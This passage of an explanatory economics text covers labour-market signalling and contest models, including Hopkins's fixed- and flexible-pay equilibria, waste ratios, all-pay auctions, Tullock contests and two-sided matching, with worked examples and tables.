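The entry signal rises from 0.63 to 1.00, although the worst job is no better than before. The signal must be high enough to deter the ablest person left out, and when jobs are scarcer, that person is abler and can signal at a lower cost. A worker of ability 0.4 used to send a signal of 0.74 and get a job worth 1.25. She would now have to send 1.00, at a cost of 1.25, for a job worth 1, so she stops signalling.

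Corollary 1 in Hopkins's paper extends the earlier result to this case: when μ rises, workers who had jobs in the easier market are worse off, and signals fall at the lower end and rise at the upper end. In the table, only workers who have dropped out signal less, but workers who keep their jobs can signal less too. If μ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, a worker of ability 0.7 still has a job, but it is now the worst one, and her signal falls from 1.23 to 1.18.

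The entry signal also depends on how bad unemployment is. If being without a job were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the entry signal would be √μ, or 0.71 when half the workers are unemployed. The ablest worker's signal would also fall, from 1.58 to 1.41, although she is in no danger of unemployment.

#### What employers must believe

When μ is 0.2, nobody in equilibrium sends a signal between 0 and 0.63. An applicant who sent 0.60 would save a little, and the firm with the worst job might want to hire her. The equilibrium depends on what employers would infer from her signal. Hopkins assumes they would be certain that her ability was below the cutoff, so they would not hire her.

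Employers never see such a signal, so their experience never contradicts this belief. The entry signal would also hold under a less harsh, more reasonable belief. Under the D1 test, employers would assume that an applicant who sends 0.60 is exactly at the cutoff, because people on either side of it gain less from sending that signal. She would then look just as good as the worst firm's present recruit, so the firm would have no reason to switch.

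The model has no failed applicants, which is harder to accept. People below the cutoff know they will not get a job, so they never try. In the French contest, 82 per cent of the 2023 candidates failed after preparing for years. The small contest above is closer to this, because applicants who are unsure of their rank compete and some of them lose. The model leaves out whatever failed applicants spend.

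### Unequal ability and unequal jobs

A market can also become tougher without any change in the average worker or job. *Which Inequality?* models contestants who divide a private endowment, such as ability or wealth, between visible performance and consumption. Performance alone determines who gets which reward.

Competition increases when endowments become more equal, because rivals are easier to overtake, and eases when rewards become more equal, because a contestant gains less by overtaking a rival. Hopkins and Kornienko call these incentive effects, and separate them from the direct effect of a larger or smaller endowment or reward.

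In one example, endowments are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Rewards are also spread evenly, and their range narrows from between 0.5 and 2.5 to between 1 and 2, so the average stays at 1.5. A person's payoff is her consumption times her reward, times a term for any satisfaction she gets from performing well. If that satisfaction is small enough, everyone gains from the narrower range. With no such satisfaction, the middle-ranked person's reward does not change, but her performance halves from 0.83 to 0.42, and her payoff rises from 1.00 to 1.63. Even the top person's payoff rises, from 2.0 to 2.5, because the performance she needs falls from 1.2 to 0.75, which more than makes up for the fall in her reward from 2.5 to 2.

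Suppose the rewards keep their narrower range, but endowments now run from 1.25 to 1.75 rather than from 1 to 2. People at the bottom gain. But a person 45 per cent of the way up the ranking sees her endowment rise from 1.45 to 1.475 and her payoff fall from 1.55 to 1.53, because those below her have gained even more and she faces stronger competition from them. Hopkins and Kornienko prove that some people in the middle always lose in this way when an equalisation raises the lowest endowment, lowers the highest and narrows every gap between ranks.

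That comparison is by rank. If we instead hold a person's endowment fixed, as natural talent is, more equal talents hurt a person of low talent. She has more rivals of middling talent, who take the middling rewards, so she gets a worse reward and her payoff falls. More equal rewards help her under either comparison.

Knowing that a job market has become more unequal is therefore not enough to predict how hard people will compete. Hopkins and Kornienko suggest that studies of inequality and happiness may so often find weak effects because their measures mix endowments with rewards, whose effects may cancel out. This is a conjecture, since by their own account nobody had collected data that separate the two.

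Fang and colleagues find that more unequal prizes discourage effort, which seems to contradict the point about rewards, but the difference is mostly in what "more unequal" means. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, measure inequality in the same tradition as Fang and colleagues, with a fixed total of prize money and a worst prize of zero. Making the top prizes bigger then means taking money from the lower ones, which widens the gaps near the top and narrows them further down. Hopkins and Kornienko widen every gap, which gives everyone more to compete for.

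Baranski and Goel then give each contestant a hidden ability. When there are two levels of ability and effort has a constant unit cost, moving prize money from lower to higher ranks raises average effort if enough contestants are of high ability. If enough are of low ability, it lowers average effort, unless the money goes to the top prize. As in Hopkins's model, a tougher contest leads abler contestants to try harder and the others to try less, so the effect on average effort depends on the proportion of each.

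### A new level of signals

All these results compare separate equilibria. Hopkins solves for the signals in an easy market and again in a tough one. When jobs become scarcer, the required signals are higher, and they stay at the new level until the workers or the jobs change again. His model does not include rival groups of applicants raising their signals year after year in response to each other.

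The required signal also has an upper limit, because no worker will send a signal that costs her more than the job is worth to her. In the scarcity example, the ablest worker sends a signal of √(1 + 3μ). As μ approaches 1, so that almost nobody gets a job, her signal approaches 2. A signal of 2 would cost her 2, the whole value of the best job.

The comparison also assumes that applicants, when they choose their signals, know how scarce jobs will be. But a doctorate takes years, so economists who started one when departments expected to make an average of 0.81 hires each could not change that choice when the figure fell to 0.52. Hopkins leaves open whether people anticipate such swings and adjust their education.

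For escalation to last, one generation's signals would have to affect the next generation's contest. Hopkins and Kornienko suggest a dynamic version of their tournament for further research. Their preliminary results indicate that the effect of inequality on growth depends heavily on whether people's performance today determines the next generation's rewards or its endowments.

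## Flexible pay and signals that are useful skills

When pay is flexible, a worker can win a better job by accepting less money for it. Hopkins shows that workers still compete for rank, because their pay and signals depend on who else is looking for work and on which jobs exist. Workers don't simply earn what they produce, as they do in Spence's model, and the best firm would not pay a mediocre wage even if only mediocre workers applied. With flexible pay, though, a tougher market makes every worker signal less, including the most able.

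In this version a worker cares about a job only for its wage, w, so her payoff is w − c(z, x). She and her firm bargain over the output of their match, π(z, s, x). Output can depend on her signal x as well as her ability z and the firm's quality s, because education may teach useful skills as well as signal ability. Hopkins also assumes that ability and firm quality are complements, since otherwise the better worker may end up at the weaker firm when pay is flexible, as in Becker's small table. He further assumes, mainly to keep the mathematics simple, that a unit of signal adds the same amount to output at every firm.

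### How bargaining sets the wage

The requirement that the matching be stable determines the wage. Suppose two workers sent the same signal, but one is slightly abler. If the firm employing the less able worker hired the abler one instead, its output would rise by π_z per unit of extra ability. The abler worker must already earn at least that much more, or she and this firm would both gain by matching. Wages must therefore rise with ability at a rate of at least π_z. By the same reasoning, profits must rise with firm quality at a rate of at least πₛ, the output added per unit of quality. Going up the ranking, output rises by exactly the sum of these two amounts, so neither wages nor profits can rise faster.

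Between two workers of equal ability, an extra unit of signal must raise the wage by what it adds to output, πₓ. Adding up all these increments gives the wage rule in Proposition 2:

w = C + ∫ π_z(t, S(t), 0) dt + ∫ πₓ(z, S(z), t) dt

The first integral runs from the lowest ability up to the worker's own, the second from zero up to her signal, and C is the lowest wage. Hopkins first derives the rule for a market in which firms can see ability. The rule also holds when firms cannot see ability, as long as abler workers send higher signals, because firms can then infer each worker's ability correctly.

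Suppose a match produces zs + x, and ability and firm quality are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that S(z) = z. With C at zero, the wage is z²/2 + x. A worker of ability 0.8 joins the firm of quality 0.8. They produce 0.64 + x; she gets 0.32 + x and the firm keeps 0.32. If the firm of quality 0.5 hired her instead, they would produce only 0.40 + x. After matching her wage, that firm would keep 0.08, less than the 0.125 it earns from its own worker.

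She gets everything that her education adds, but the firm keeps half of the rest.

### Signalling for a higher wage

Now hide the workers' abilities. If a worker sends the signal of someone slightly abler, firms will pay her for ability she does not have, and also for the extra skill, which she does have. Against this she has to set the cost of the extra signal. Nobody wants to pass for anyone else when

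x′ = π_z / (cₓ − πₓ)

As under fixed pay, the least able worker chooses the signal that would suit her if her job were already settled. Hopkins proves in Proposition 3 that, given this choice, the equation has exactly one solution and all other workers signal more than is good for them.

His example uses the output above, zs + x, and a signalling cost of x² − xz + x. An extra unit of signal costs 2x − z + 1 and adds 1 to output, so the equation becomes

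x′ = z/(2x − z)

If a worker with zero ability sends no signal, the solution is x = z. If firms could see a worker's ability, she would study only until the cost of another unit equaled what it added, at x = z/2.

A worker of ability 0.8 therefore sends a signal of 0.8, which costs her 0.80 and brings a wage of 1.12. If everyone studied half as much, she would earn 0.72 at a cost of 0.24. Her extra education adds 0.40 to output but costs her 0.56, and she gets it only because firms would otherwise think she was less able. In general, a worker's wage minus her signalling cost is z²/2 in equilibrium and would be 3z²/4 at the efficient signal, so the contest lowers her net gain by a third. Her firm earns z²/2 in both cases.

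### Tougher markets with flexible pay

For the effect of competition, go back to the useless signal that costs x²/(2z), and let worker and firm bargain over an output of zs. The equation becomes

x x′ = z S(z)

In the easy market, S(z) = z and the solution is x ≈ 0.816 z^1.5. In the tough market, abler rivals lower S(z) to z², and the solution is x ≈ 0.707 z².

| Ability | Signal, easy | Signal, tough | Wage, easy | Wage, tough | Payoff, easy | Payoff, tough |
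|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.102 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.530 | 0.398 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.035 |
| 1.00 | 0.816 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Hopkins proves that this pattern is general. In a tougher market, everyone above the lowest ability signals less and is worse off (Proposition 5), and also earns less (Proposition 6).

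The wage for any given signal is also lower in the tough market. In the example, a signal of 0.5 earns 0.26 in the easy market and 0.20 in the tough one, even though the worker who sends it in the tough market has higher ability (0.84 against 0.72). In Spence's equilibria, more able rivals never lower a worker's pay.

With fixed pay, the same tough market made workers above 0.75 signal more. The equation there was x x′ = z S′(z), so the incentive to signal depended on the slope of S, whereas with flexible pay it depends on its level. A worker on fixed pay who overtakes a few rivals keeps the whole improvement in her job, so her incentive depends on how much better the next job is. Abler rivals make S steeper for strong workers and flatter for weak ones. With flexible pay, the better firm keeps whatever its own quality adds to output. The worker gains only the pay for the extra ability that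 firms credit her with, and ability is worth more at a better firm. Abler rivals push all workers except the ablest into worse firms, so they gain less by seeming abler. The ablest worker has the best job in both markets, but she can also signal less because the workers just below her do.

Flexible pay also removes the jump in signals when there are fewer jobs than workers. Hopkins assumes that the worst firm, which can choose among people with no other offer, pays its worker no more than she would get if unemployed. Workers below the cutoff would then gain nothing by taking her place, so she doesn't need a high entry signal to keep them out. The earlier scarcity example had jobs of quality 1 to 2 and unemployment worth nothing. If matches in that example produce zs, the most able worker's signal falls from 1.24 to 1.08 when the share of workers without a job rises from a fifth to a half.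 Under fixed pay it rose from 1.26 to 1.58.

Less signalling is a gain when the signal is useless. Proposition 8 extends this result to useful signals. Under flexible pay, workers still get more education than is efficient, and a tougher market brings them closer to the efficient amount. If the quality of every job in Hopkins's example halves, the signal falls from z to about 0.81z, while the efficient signal stays at z/2 because a unit of education still adds 1 to output. The loss from excess education falls from 0.25z² to about 0.10z². Workers are still worse off, with a payoff of about 0.40z² instead of 0.50z², because their wages fall by more than they save on education.

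### The hold-up problem under fixed pay

Under flexible pay, a worker receives everything her education adds to output, so the amount of education that is best for her is also best for her and the firm together. The two amounts differ if she gets a fixed share of output, because she then bears the whole cost of her education while the firm keeps part of the return. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party invests too little because it must invest before the returns are shared and knows the other will take some of them.

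Competition for jobs has the opposite effect, but Hopkins shows in Proposition 7 that the hold-up problem outweighs it at the bottom of the market. The least able worker gets only as much education as is privately worthwhile, which is too little, and workers just above her also get too little. Further up, competition increases each worker's education and may raise it above the efficient level, but it is also possible that all workers get too little.

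Suppose a match produces 2zs + x, where x is the education the worker uses as a signal. She receives half the output, and the education costs her x/2 + x²/(2z). Without a contest she would get no education, because her half of what it adds, x/2, is less than its cost for any positive x. The efficient amount, which also counts the firm's half, is z/2. In the contest she gets 0.816 z^1.5 in the easy market and z² in the tough one.

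| Ability | Efficient signal | Signal, easy | Signal, tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

In the easy market, workers below 0.375 get too little education and those above get too much. In the tough market, the dividing line is 0.5. The weakest workers get even less education than in the easy market and the strongest get even more, so both move further from the efficient amount. Workers between about 0.45 and 0.67 move closer to it. Proposition 7 guarantees only that the weakest workers move further away.

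### When ability is visible

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (2000), in *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in Large Economies*, studied a market in which skill isn't hidden. Both sides invest before they meet, everyone can see the results, and partners bargain over what they produce. They write about buyers and sellers but note that the model could equally describe workers and firms. Suppose a worker with skill 2 and a firm with a machine of quality 2 produce 4 together, and would produce 6 if she raised her skill to 3. If they always split output equally, she gains only 1 of the extra 2, so she won't pay 1.5 for the training. With many similar firms around, she can play them off against each other for a larger share. They prove that a large market always has an equilibrium in which everyone invests efficiently.

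There may be other equilibria. In one example, investments become much more productive once the product of the two partners' investments exceeds a half. The pair at the top of the market would roughly triple its joint gain if each partner invested 1.2 instead of 0.67. But neither partner gains from investing more alone, because nobody on the other side has invested enough to make it worthwhile. The same market has another equilibrium in which the pairs at the bottom invest too much. If people differ more widely, these equilibria can disappear, because someone who finds investing very easy will invest a lot anyway, and others then have a partner worth investing for.

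Firms do not invest in Hopkins's model, so this coordination failure cannot arise. The excess under flexible pay comes entirely from hidden ability, since workers would choose the efficient amount if firms could see their ability.

Under fixed pay, wages cannot reward investment in this way, but Peters and Siow (2001) argued in *Competing Premarital Investment* that a better partner can. In their marriage market, parents invest in their child's wealth, which both spouses enjoy. Parents who took their child's future spouse as given would ignore the benefit to the other family and invest too little. In a large market, though, parents expect their child to marry someone richer if they invest more. Where the sons' and daughters' families have the same range of wealth, each extra unit of wealth brings a spouse who is one unit richer. This doubles the parents' return, making it equal to the unit's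 value to the two families together, so investment is efficient even though no money changes hands between them.

Later work undermined this result. Peters (2007), in *The pre-marital investment game*, worked out the equilibria of markets with a finite number of people and found that both sides invest too much in the limit as that number grows.

Bhaskar and Hopkins (2016), in *Marriage as a Rat Race*, objected to what families expect in Peters and Siow's model. If all families are alike and invest the same amount, a family that invests slightly less expects a slightly poorer spouse for its child, but no such spouse exists. If children can only be matched with the people available, many levels of investment can be equilibria, some too low and some too high. These equilibria persist because a child whose parents invest less than the rest may be left with no partner.

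Bhaskar and Hopkins add luck, so that a child's quality depends on both the parents' investment and chance. There is then always someone a little better or a little worse to marry, and the model has a single equilibrium. Investment is efficient if the two sides are alike in every respect, and otherwise it is nearly always excessive. In their simplest version, the marginal costs of the two sides multiply to 1 when investment is efficient. If luck is evenly spread among boys but tilted towards good luck among girls, the product can be 4/3. If luck is normally distributed, however, the product stays at 1 even when luck varies more on one side. Unequal numbers also lead to too much investment, and the more numerous side invests more than the scarcer one. Workers and firms are hardly ever alike in numbers or in luck, so too much investment is the likelier outcome if the model carries over to hiring.

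Competition for partners can therefore push investment too high under fixed pay even when nobody's ability is hidden. The underinvestment by the weakest workers in Hopkins's model has to do with their knowing that they will come last. In Bhaskar and Hopkins's model, nobody knows this when investing, and everyone has some reason to compete. Candidates who are unsure how they will rank, like those in the French contest, may be closer to the second case.

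### America and Europe

Hopkins suggested, without testing the comparison, that the flexible model is closer to the American labour market and the fixed one to European markets. If so, a shortage of jobs would lead Americans of every ability to get less education, while in Europe the most able would get more and the least able would get less. He thought that fixed pay could create a "serious poverty trap" for people of low ability.

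His examples do not divide neatly between Europe and America. The European universities fit, but the hospitals he named as another case of fixed pay are American. The model depends on whether an employer can adjust the offer to the person, and employers in the same country can differ in this.

The American evidence he cites doesn't fit the flexible-pay model either. He reports that Ramey and Ramey (2009) found parents spending more time on their children's education in response to stiffer competition for university places, whereas the model predicts that everyone will invest less. A university place is arguably a fixed prize, which would explain the difference, but then this part of American education fits the model meant for Europe.

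A fair test would compare people of the same ability, measured before they choose their education, in good and bad job markets. Under flexible pay, a bad market should lower education and starting pay at every level of ability. Where employers follow a fixed pay scale, a bad market should lower education among weaker students, raise it among stronger ones, and leave the pay for any given job unchanged. Comparing average education would not show which case applies, because under a fixed pay scale the average can move in either direction.

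## How much of the prize applicants spend competing

In the first worked example with fixed pay, every worker spends half of what her job is worth to her on getting it. When her rivals become abler, so that a worker of ability z gets a job worth z² instead of z, the share rises to two thirds. Frankel and Kartik asked what determines shares like these.

A worker's gain from being recognised is the difference between what she would get if employers knew her ability without her having to signal it and what she would get if they took her for the least able person in the market. The waste ratio is the share of this gain that she spends on signalling. If recognition is worth 30,000 euros to her and she gives up time and fees worth 12,000 euros to get it, her waste ratio is 40 per cent. The ratio leaves out anything useful she learns along the way and anything the employer gains by hiring the right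 person.

### Two elasticities

Suppose a worker receives a benefit of vẑ^β, where ẑ is the ability employers think she has and v is the stakes. The exponent β is the elasticity of the benefit, so if employers think she is 1 per cent abler, her benefit rises by about β per cent. Doubling her perceived ability doubles her benefit when β is 1 and quadruples it when β is 2.

An applicant of ability z who sends signal x bears a cost of D(x)/z^σ. The function D, which is the same for everyone, describes how hard each signal is to produce. The exponent σ measures how much ability lowers this cost. If σ is 1, doubling ability halves the cost of a given signal, and if σ is 2, it cuts the cost to a quarter.

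In a separating equilibrium nobody gains by passing for someone slightly abler, so the extra cost of doing so must equal the extra benefit:

D′(x) x′(z) / z^σ = vβz^(β−1)

Multiply both sides by z^σ. The left side is then the rate at which D(x(z)) rises with ability, and the right side is vβz^(β+σ−1). Adding up from zero ability, where the signal is zero, gives

D(x(z)) = v × β/(β+σ) × z^(β+σ)

Her own cost is this amount divided by z^σ, or β/(β+σ) times her benefit, vz^β. The waste ratio is therefore

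W = β/(β + σ)

and it is the same for workers of every ability. In the first worked example β and σ are both 1, so the ratio is one half. Abler rivals raised β to 2 and the ratio to two thirds. If σ had been 2 in the first example, abler people would have found it easier to stand apart and the ratio would have been one third.

We are unlikely to know either elasticity exactly, but rough estimates still narrow the range of possible waste. If β is 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, each worker wastes between 40 and 67 per cent of her gain. When the elasticities vary with ability, each worker's waste ratio is a weighted average of β/(β+σ) over all abilities below her own, because she has to keep ahead of the workers there.

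### Harder tests and bigger prizes

Neither the stakes v nor the difficulty D appears in the formula. Difficulty drops out because a signal matters only for its cost, so changing D changes only which signal goes with which cost. In the first worked example, a signal of x costs x²/(2z) and each worker sends x = z. If every signal became twice as costly, each worker would send a smaller signal, about 0.71z, and her total cost would still be z/2.

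Doubling the value of every job doubles what workers spend on signals, so the share of the prize they spend is unchanged. To see why, suppose the cost of every signal doubles too. All payoffs then double, so workers send the same signals at twice the cost, and the share stays the same. Returning the cost of signals to its original level does not change what workers spend, as the last paragraph showed. In the example, a job worth 2z leads a worker to spend z.

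Frankel and Kartik apply this to American college admissions, where some reformers want shorter and easier tests and others want harder ones. If applicants compete as in the model, neither change would necessarily reduce the resources they use up competing.

The result depends on ability reducing the cost of every signal by the same proportion. In one of Frankel and Kartik's counter-examples, the cost is x²/(z + x). Ability helps with small signals, but a very large signal costs everyone about the same. Workers waste two thirds of the value of a job worth 0.75z and four fifths of the value of one worth 2.8z, because higher stakes push them towards signals so large that ability hardly matters. If the cost is x²/z + x³/z² instead, ability matters more for larger signals, and the share wasted falls from one half towards one third as the stakes rise. Drilling for a test for ever longer hours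 probably resembles the first case, and writing research that few people could write probably resembles the second. Whether higher stakes raise or lower the share wasted therefore depends on how applicants compete.

### Many candidates for one post

In the earlier contest for a single job, a candidate won if all her rivals were less able than she was. With N candidates, a post worth v to whoever gets it and a share G(z) of people below ability z, her expected benefit is

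v × G(z)^(N−1)

When ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is vz^(N−1), so β is N − 1. Each additional rival makes a candidate's chances more sensitive to her ability. If σ is 1, the waste ratio is (N − 1)/N. The table also includes a candidate who is abler than 90 per cent of the population. All amounts are percentages of the post's value.

| Candidates | Waste ratio | Her chance of winning | She spends | She keeps, on average |
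|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% | 35% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.003% | 0.003% | almost nothing |

With ten candidates, she has a 39 per cent chance of getting the post and spends 35 per cent of its value competing for it. Her average gain from applying is only 4 per cent of the post's value. With 100 candidates, she almost gives up, and her chance of getting the post falls further than her spending does.

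A stronger cost advantage reduces waste only slowly. With ten candidates, raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers the waste ratio from 90 to 82 per cent, and σ would have to reach 9 to lower it to 50 per cent. The ratio also rises if more people are near the top of the range. If G(z) is z², the ratio with ten candidates is 95 per cent.

#### Who does the spending

In this example, the candidates together spend (N − 1)/N of the post's value, which equals the waste ratio. The next table shows the average split of this spending between winners and losers.

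| Candidates | Average candidate | Winner | All losers together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 47% | 43% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 49% | 99% |

When a hundred candidates compete for a post, each spends on average only 1 per cent of its value, but together they spend nearly all of it. Unsuccessful candidates account for about half of that total. Hopkins's model leaves out this spending.

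Frankel and Kartik prove that the total candidates spend competing approaches the full value of the posts when the number of posts is fixed and the number of similar candidates keeps growing. A winner still comes out ahead, having spent about half the post's value. But no candidate can count on winning, so before the result is known the contest is worth almost nothing to any of them.

#### More than one post

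With m identical posts, a candidate succeeds if fewer than m rivals are abler than she is. Frankel and Kartik prove (Proposition 1) that, at every ability level, the waste ratio rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of posts. This also holds when candidates differ in known ways, such as how much they value a post.

When three candidates compete for one post, each wastes two thirds of their expected benefit, if ability is evenly spread and σ is 1. With two posts, the most able possible candidate wastes one third and the weakest close to one half. A candidate then only has to avoid coming last, so a small lead in ability matters less.

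As the number of candidates grows, competition uses up the whole value of the posts only if the number of posts does not grow too. Suppose the contest is very large and the best fifth of candidates get posts. Candidates with ability above 0.8 are then practically certain to succeed, and they all send about the same signal, just high enough to keep out those below 0.8. A successful candidate at the 0.8 cutoff spends the whole value of her post, but the ablest spends only 80 per cent, because the same signal costs her less. Together, the successful candidates spend about 89 per cent of the value of their posts.

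In the French round of 2023 there were enough posts for 19 per cent of the candidates. The comparison is loose, because French posts differ, each discipline holds its own contest, and a doctorate is far from useless. Still, it suggests that the share of candidates who succeed may matter more than the number of candidates.

### An auction in which everyone pays

Economists had already worked out most of this mathematics for auctions. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder gets the object, but every bidder pays her bid, including the losers. A signalling contest for one job has the same structure, with the job as the object and what each applicant spends on signalling as her bid.

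If the post's value and σ are both 1, a candidate of ability z has a payoff equal to her chance of winning minus D(x)/z. Multiplying this by z does not change her best choice, and gives z times her chance of winning, minus D(x). This is the payoff of a bidder who values the object at z and pays a bid of D(x). An abler candidate, for whom signalling is easier, corresponds to a bidder who values the object more.

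In an ordinary auction with rising bids, the winner pays roughly what the runner-up would have paid. By a standard theorem, revenue equivalence, a bidder pays the same on average when losers must pay their bids too. A candidate's waste ratio is therefore the expected value of her best rival, given that she wins, as a fraction of her own. Among ten candidates, one with ability 0.9 can win only if all nine rivals are below 0.9, in which case the best of them has an expected ability of 0.81. Dividing 0.81 by 0.9 gives the 90 per cent in the table. More candidates mean a closer runner-up and hence more waste. In an auction the auctioneer keeps the bids, but nobody receives the hours that candidates spend on a useless signal.

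#### One prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a committee should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answered a version of his question for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort. Their contestants have hidden abilities, and the two who exert the most effort win the first and second prizes, in that order. They describe the model as equivalent to an all-pay auction with several prizes.

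Putting the whole sum into a single first prize draws the most total effort if each unit of effort is no harder than the last. A second prize encourages contestants of middling and low ability, who are more likely to win it than the first. But it weakens the incentive for the ablest, who then lose less by missing the first prize, and in this case their effort falls by more than the others' effort rises.

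If each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, a second prize may increase total effort. In an example by Moldovanu and Sela, three contestants each bear a burden equal to a personal parameter times the square of their effort, with the parameters spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Total effort is highest when the winner gets about 63 per cent of the prize money and the runner-up about 37 per cent.

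Applicants care more about the burden of the contest than about the amount of effort, and the two can move in opposite directions. With a single prize, the three contestants' costs add up to 84 per cent of the prize money on average. The 63–37 division lowers this to about 80 per cent, although total effort rises, because the contestants share the effort more evenly and each additional unit is less of a burden for someone who has done little. Two equal prizes lower it to 79 per cent. These percentages do not depend on cost being the square of effort, by the same argument as for harder tests. An organiser who wanted as little effort as possible would choose two equal prizes, as Moldovanu and Sela note for the case of constant unit costs.

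Frankel and Kartik's proposition is about adding posts, which differs from dividing a fixed sum among more posts. A university that replaced one well-paid post with two modest ones would be dividing the sum.

### What luck preserves

In all these contests the highest signal always wins. The best-known alternative comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying for political favours. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes his model, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals her effort divided by everyone's total effort. Each unit of effort is like a lottery ticket, so the person who makes the most effort may still lose. A more general version raises each effort to a power ε before comparing them. Effort makes no difference when ε is zero and counts more as ε approaches 1.

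When ε is 1 and each unit of effort costs one unit, each of n identical contestants spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, so together they spend (n − 1)/n. Ten contestants spend 90 per cent of it, the same share as in the signalling contest with evenly spread abilities and σ = 1.

Contestants spend a smaller share of the prize when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Let γ be the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) shows that n contestants together spend a share of the prize equal to (n − 1)/n divided by γ. If cost rises with the square of effort, γ is 2, so ten contestants spend 45 per cent of the prize, and the total never exceeds half however many enter.

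Making the task harder in this sense reduces waste in a Tullock contest but has no effect in a signalling contest. A Tullock contest works like a lottery, and a player who buys fewer tickets loses only part of her chance of winning, so she can ease off when tickets become expensive. An applicant who eases off in a signalling contest falls behind every rival who was just below her. When there are many such rivals, she has to keep up however hard the task becomes, and her effort uses up everything she would gain from the job.

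When luck affects who wins, the share of the prize that contestants spend can also depend on the prize's size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest with an element of chance, in which a fixed fraction of contestants win and cost rises with the square of effort. Doubling the prize doubles effort and so quadruples its cost, so contestants spend twice as large a share of the prize. For big enough prizes the calculated share exceeds one. The calculation can't describe how people would behave at those prizes, because anyone expecting to spend more than she will win would do better to make no effort.

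Hiring involves some luck, because committees disagree about dossiers and a candidate may draw a sympathetic reader. Where such luck is common, applicants probably waste less than the (N − 1)/N of the prize that they waste in the signalling contest. In contests more generally, Dickson and colleagues report that lobbyists often spend very little compared with what they stand to gain, while people in laboratory contests spend more than the theory predicts. They suggest that the size of the prize explains both, because the more money people win, the less they value an extra unit of it.

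### When employers signal too

Employers also compete for applicants, with new buildings, famous staff and advertising. Hoppe and colleagues let both sides signal. Their model matches men with women, who can be read as workers and firms. A worker of ability z and a firm of quality y produce 2zy together and share it equally. Neither side can observe the other's quality, so workers and firms are matched in order of their signals, highest with highest.

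In this model, a given signal costs every worker the same. Signals can still reveal ability, because an abler worker gains more from joining a better firm and so will spend more to get there. If we divide her payoff by her ability, her problem becomes Frankel and Kartik's with σ = 1.

In a large market where workers and firms have the same distribution of quality, a worker of ability z joins a firm of quality z. Her share of the output is z², and she spends z²/2 of it on signalling. Her firm receives and spends the same amounts, so together they produce 2z² and waste exactly half of it on signalling.

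Each matched pair spends half its output competing, whatever the distributions of worker ability and firm quality, although one side may spend most of that half. If abilities bunch near the top, so that a worker of ability z can get only a firm of quality z⁹, she spends 90 per cent of her share competing and the firm spends 10 per cent of its own. A worker in that market is about as badly off as a candidate with nine rivals for one post, even though half the total output is left.

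In smaller markets, the two sides spend less than half of the prize competing. The table compares this market with the contest for one post, assuming that quality is evenly spread on both sides.

| N | N candidates, one post: share of the post's value | N workers and N firms: share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 43% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |

In a small market, the next worker down may well be much less able and so easy to stay ahead of, but in a large market someone is always close behind.

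#### Why the half does not become the whole

Hoppe and colleagues explain the limit by the loss each worker's presence causes other workers. Suppose three workers have abilities 1, 2 and 3, and three firms have qualities 1, 2 and 3. If the ablest worker left, the second would move up to the best firm and gain 2, and the third would move up to the middle firm and gain 1. Her presence therefore reduces the other two workers' combined share of output by 3. By the revenue equivalence theorem from auction theory, a worker's spending on signals equals, on average, the loss she causes other workers. The ablest worker's share of output is 9, so if she spends 3 she keeps 6.

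Her presence also benefits the firms, since each has a better worker than it would without her. She does not compete for that part of her contribution, and it remains a net gain however large the market grows.

A contest for a single post offers no such protection. The winner deprives the runner-up of the entire prize, and with many candidates the runner-up is nearly as able as the winner, so the harm is almost as large as the winner's gain. In the matching market, a displaced worker drops only to the next job down. The single-post contest also has no employer who takes a share of a larger output.

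More applicants can still leave the whole market worse off. Hoppe and colleagues give an example with three firms and workers whose abilities bunch near the top. Adding workers raises output, since the best three of a larger group are more able. But signalling at first rises faster than output, so the total left after signalling falls from 2.08 with three workers until there are eight. It then rises slightly, approaching 1.5 as more workers are added.

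#### When sorting is worth its cost

Workers and firms could instead be matched at random, which requires no signalling but produces less. In a large market with the same distribution on both sides, sorting produces an average of 2E[z²] per pair, where E is the average over all workers. Signalling uses up half of that, leaving E[z²], while random matching produces 2(E[z])². Sorting by signals therefore leaves more than random matching only if E[z²] exceeds 2(E[z])², which means the standard deviation of ability exceeds its mean.

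That condition is hard to meet. When ability is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.29, well below the mean of 0.5. Sorting raises output per pair from 0.50 to 0.67, but only 0.33 is left after signalling. Sorting leaves more than random matching only if a few people are much more able than the rest. If nine workers in ten have ability close to 1 and almost all the others are close to 10, with a few people at every level in between and below, sorting leaves about 10.9 per pair after signalling, compared with about 7.2 under random matching.

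The condition is easier to meet when only workers signal, which is closer to Hopkins's model and to most hiring, since applicants can usually tell a good employer from a bad one. Signalling then uses up a quarter of output instead of half, and the standard deviation has to be only about 58 per cent of the mean. An even spread of ability between 0 and 1 meets this threshold exactly, so sorting and random matching do equally well.

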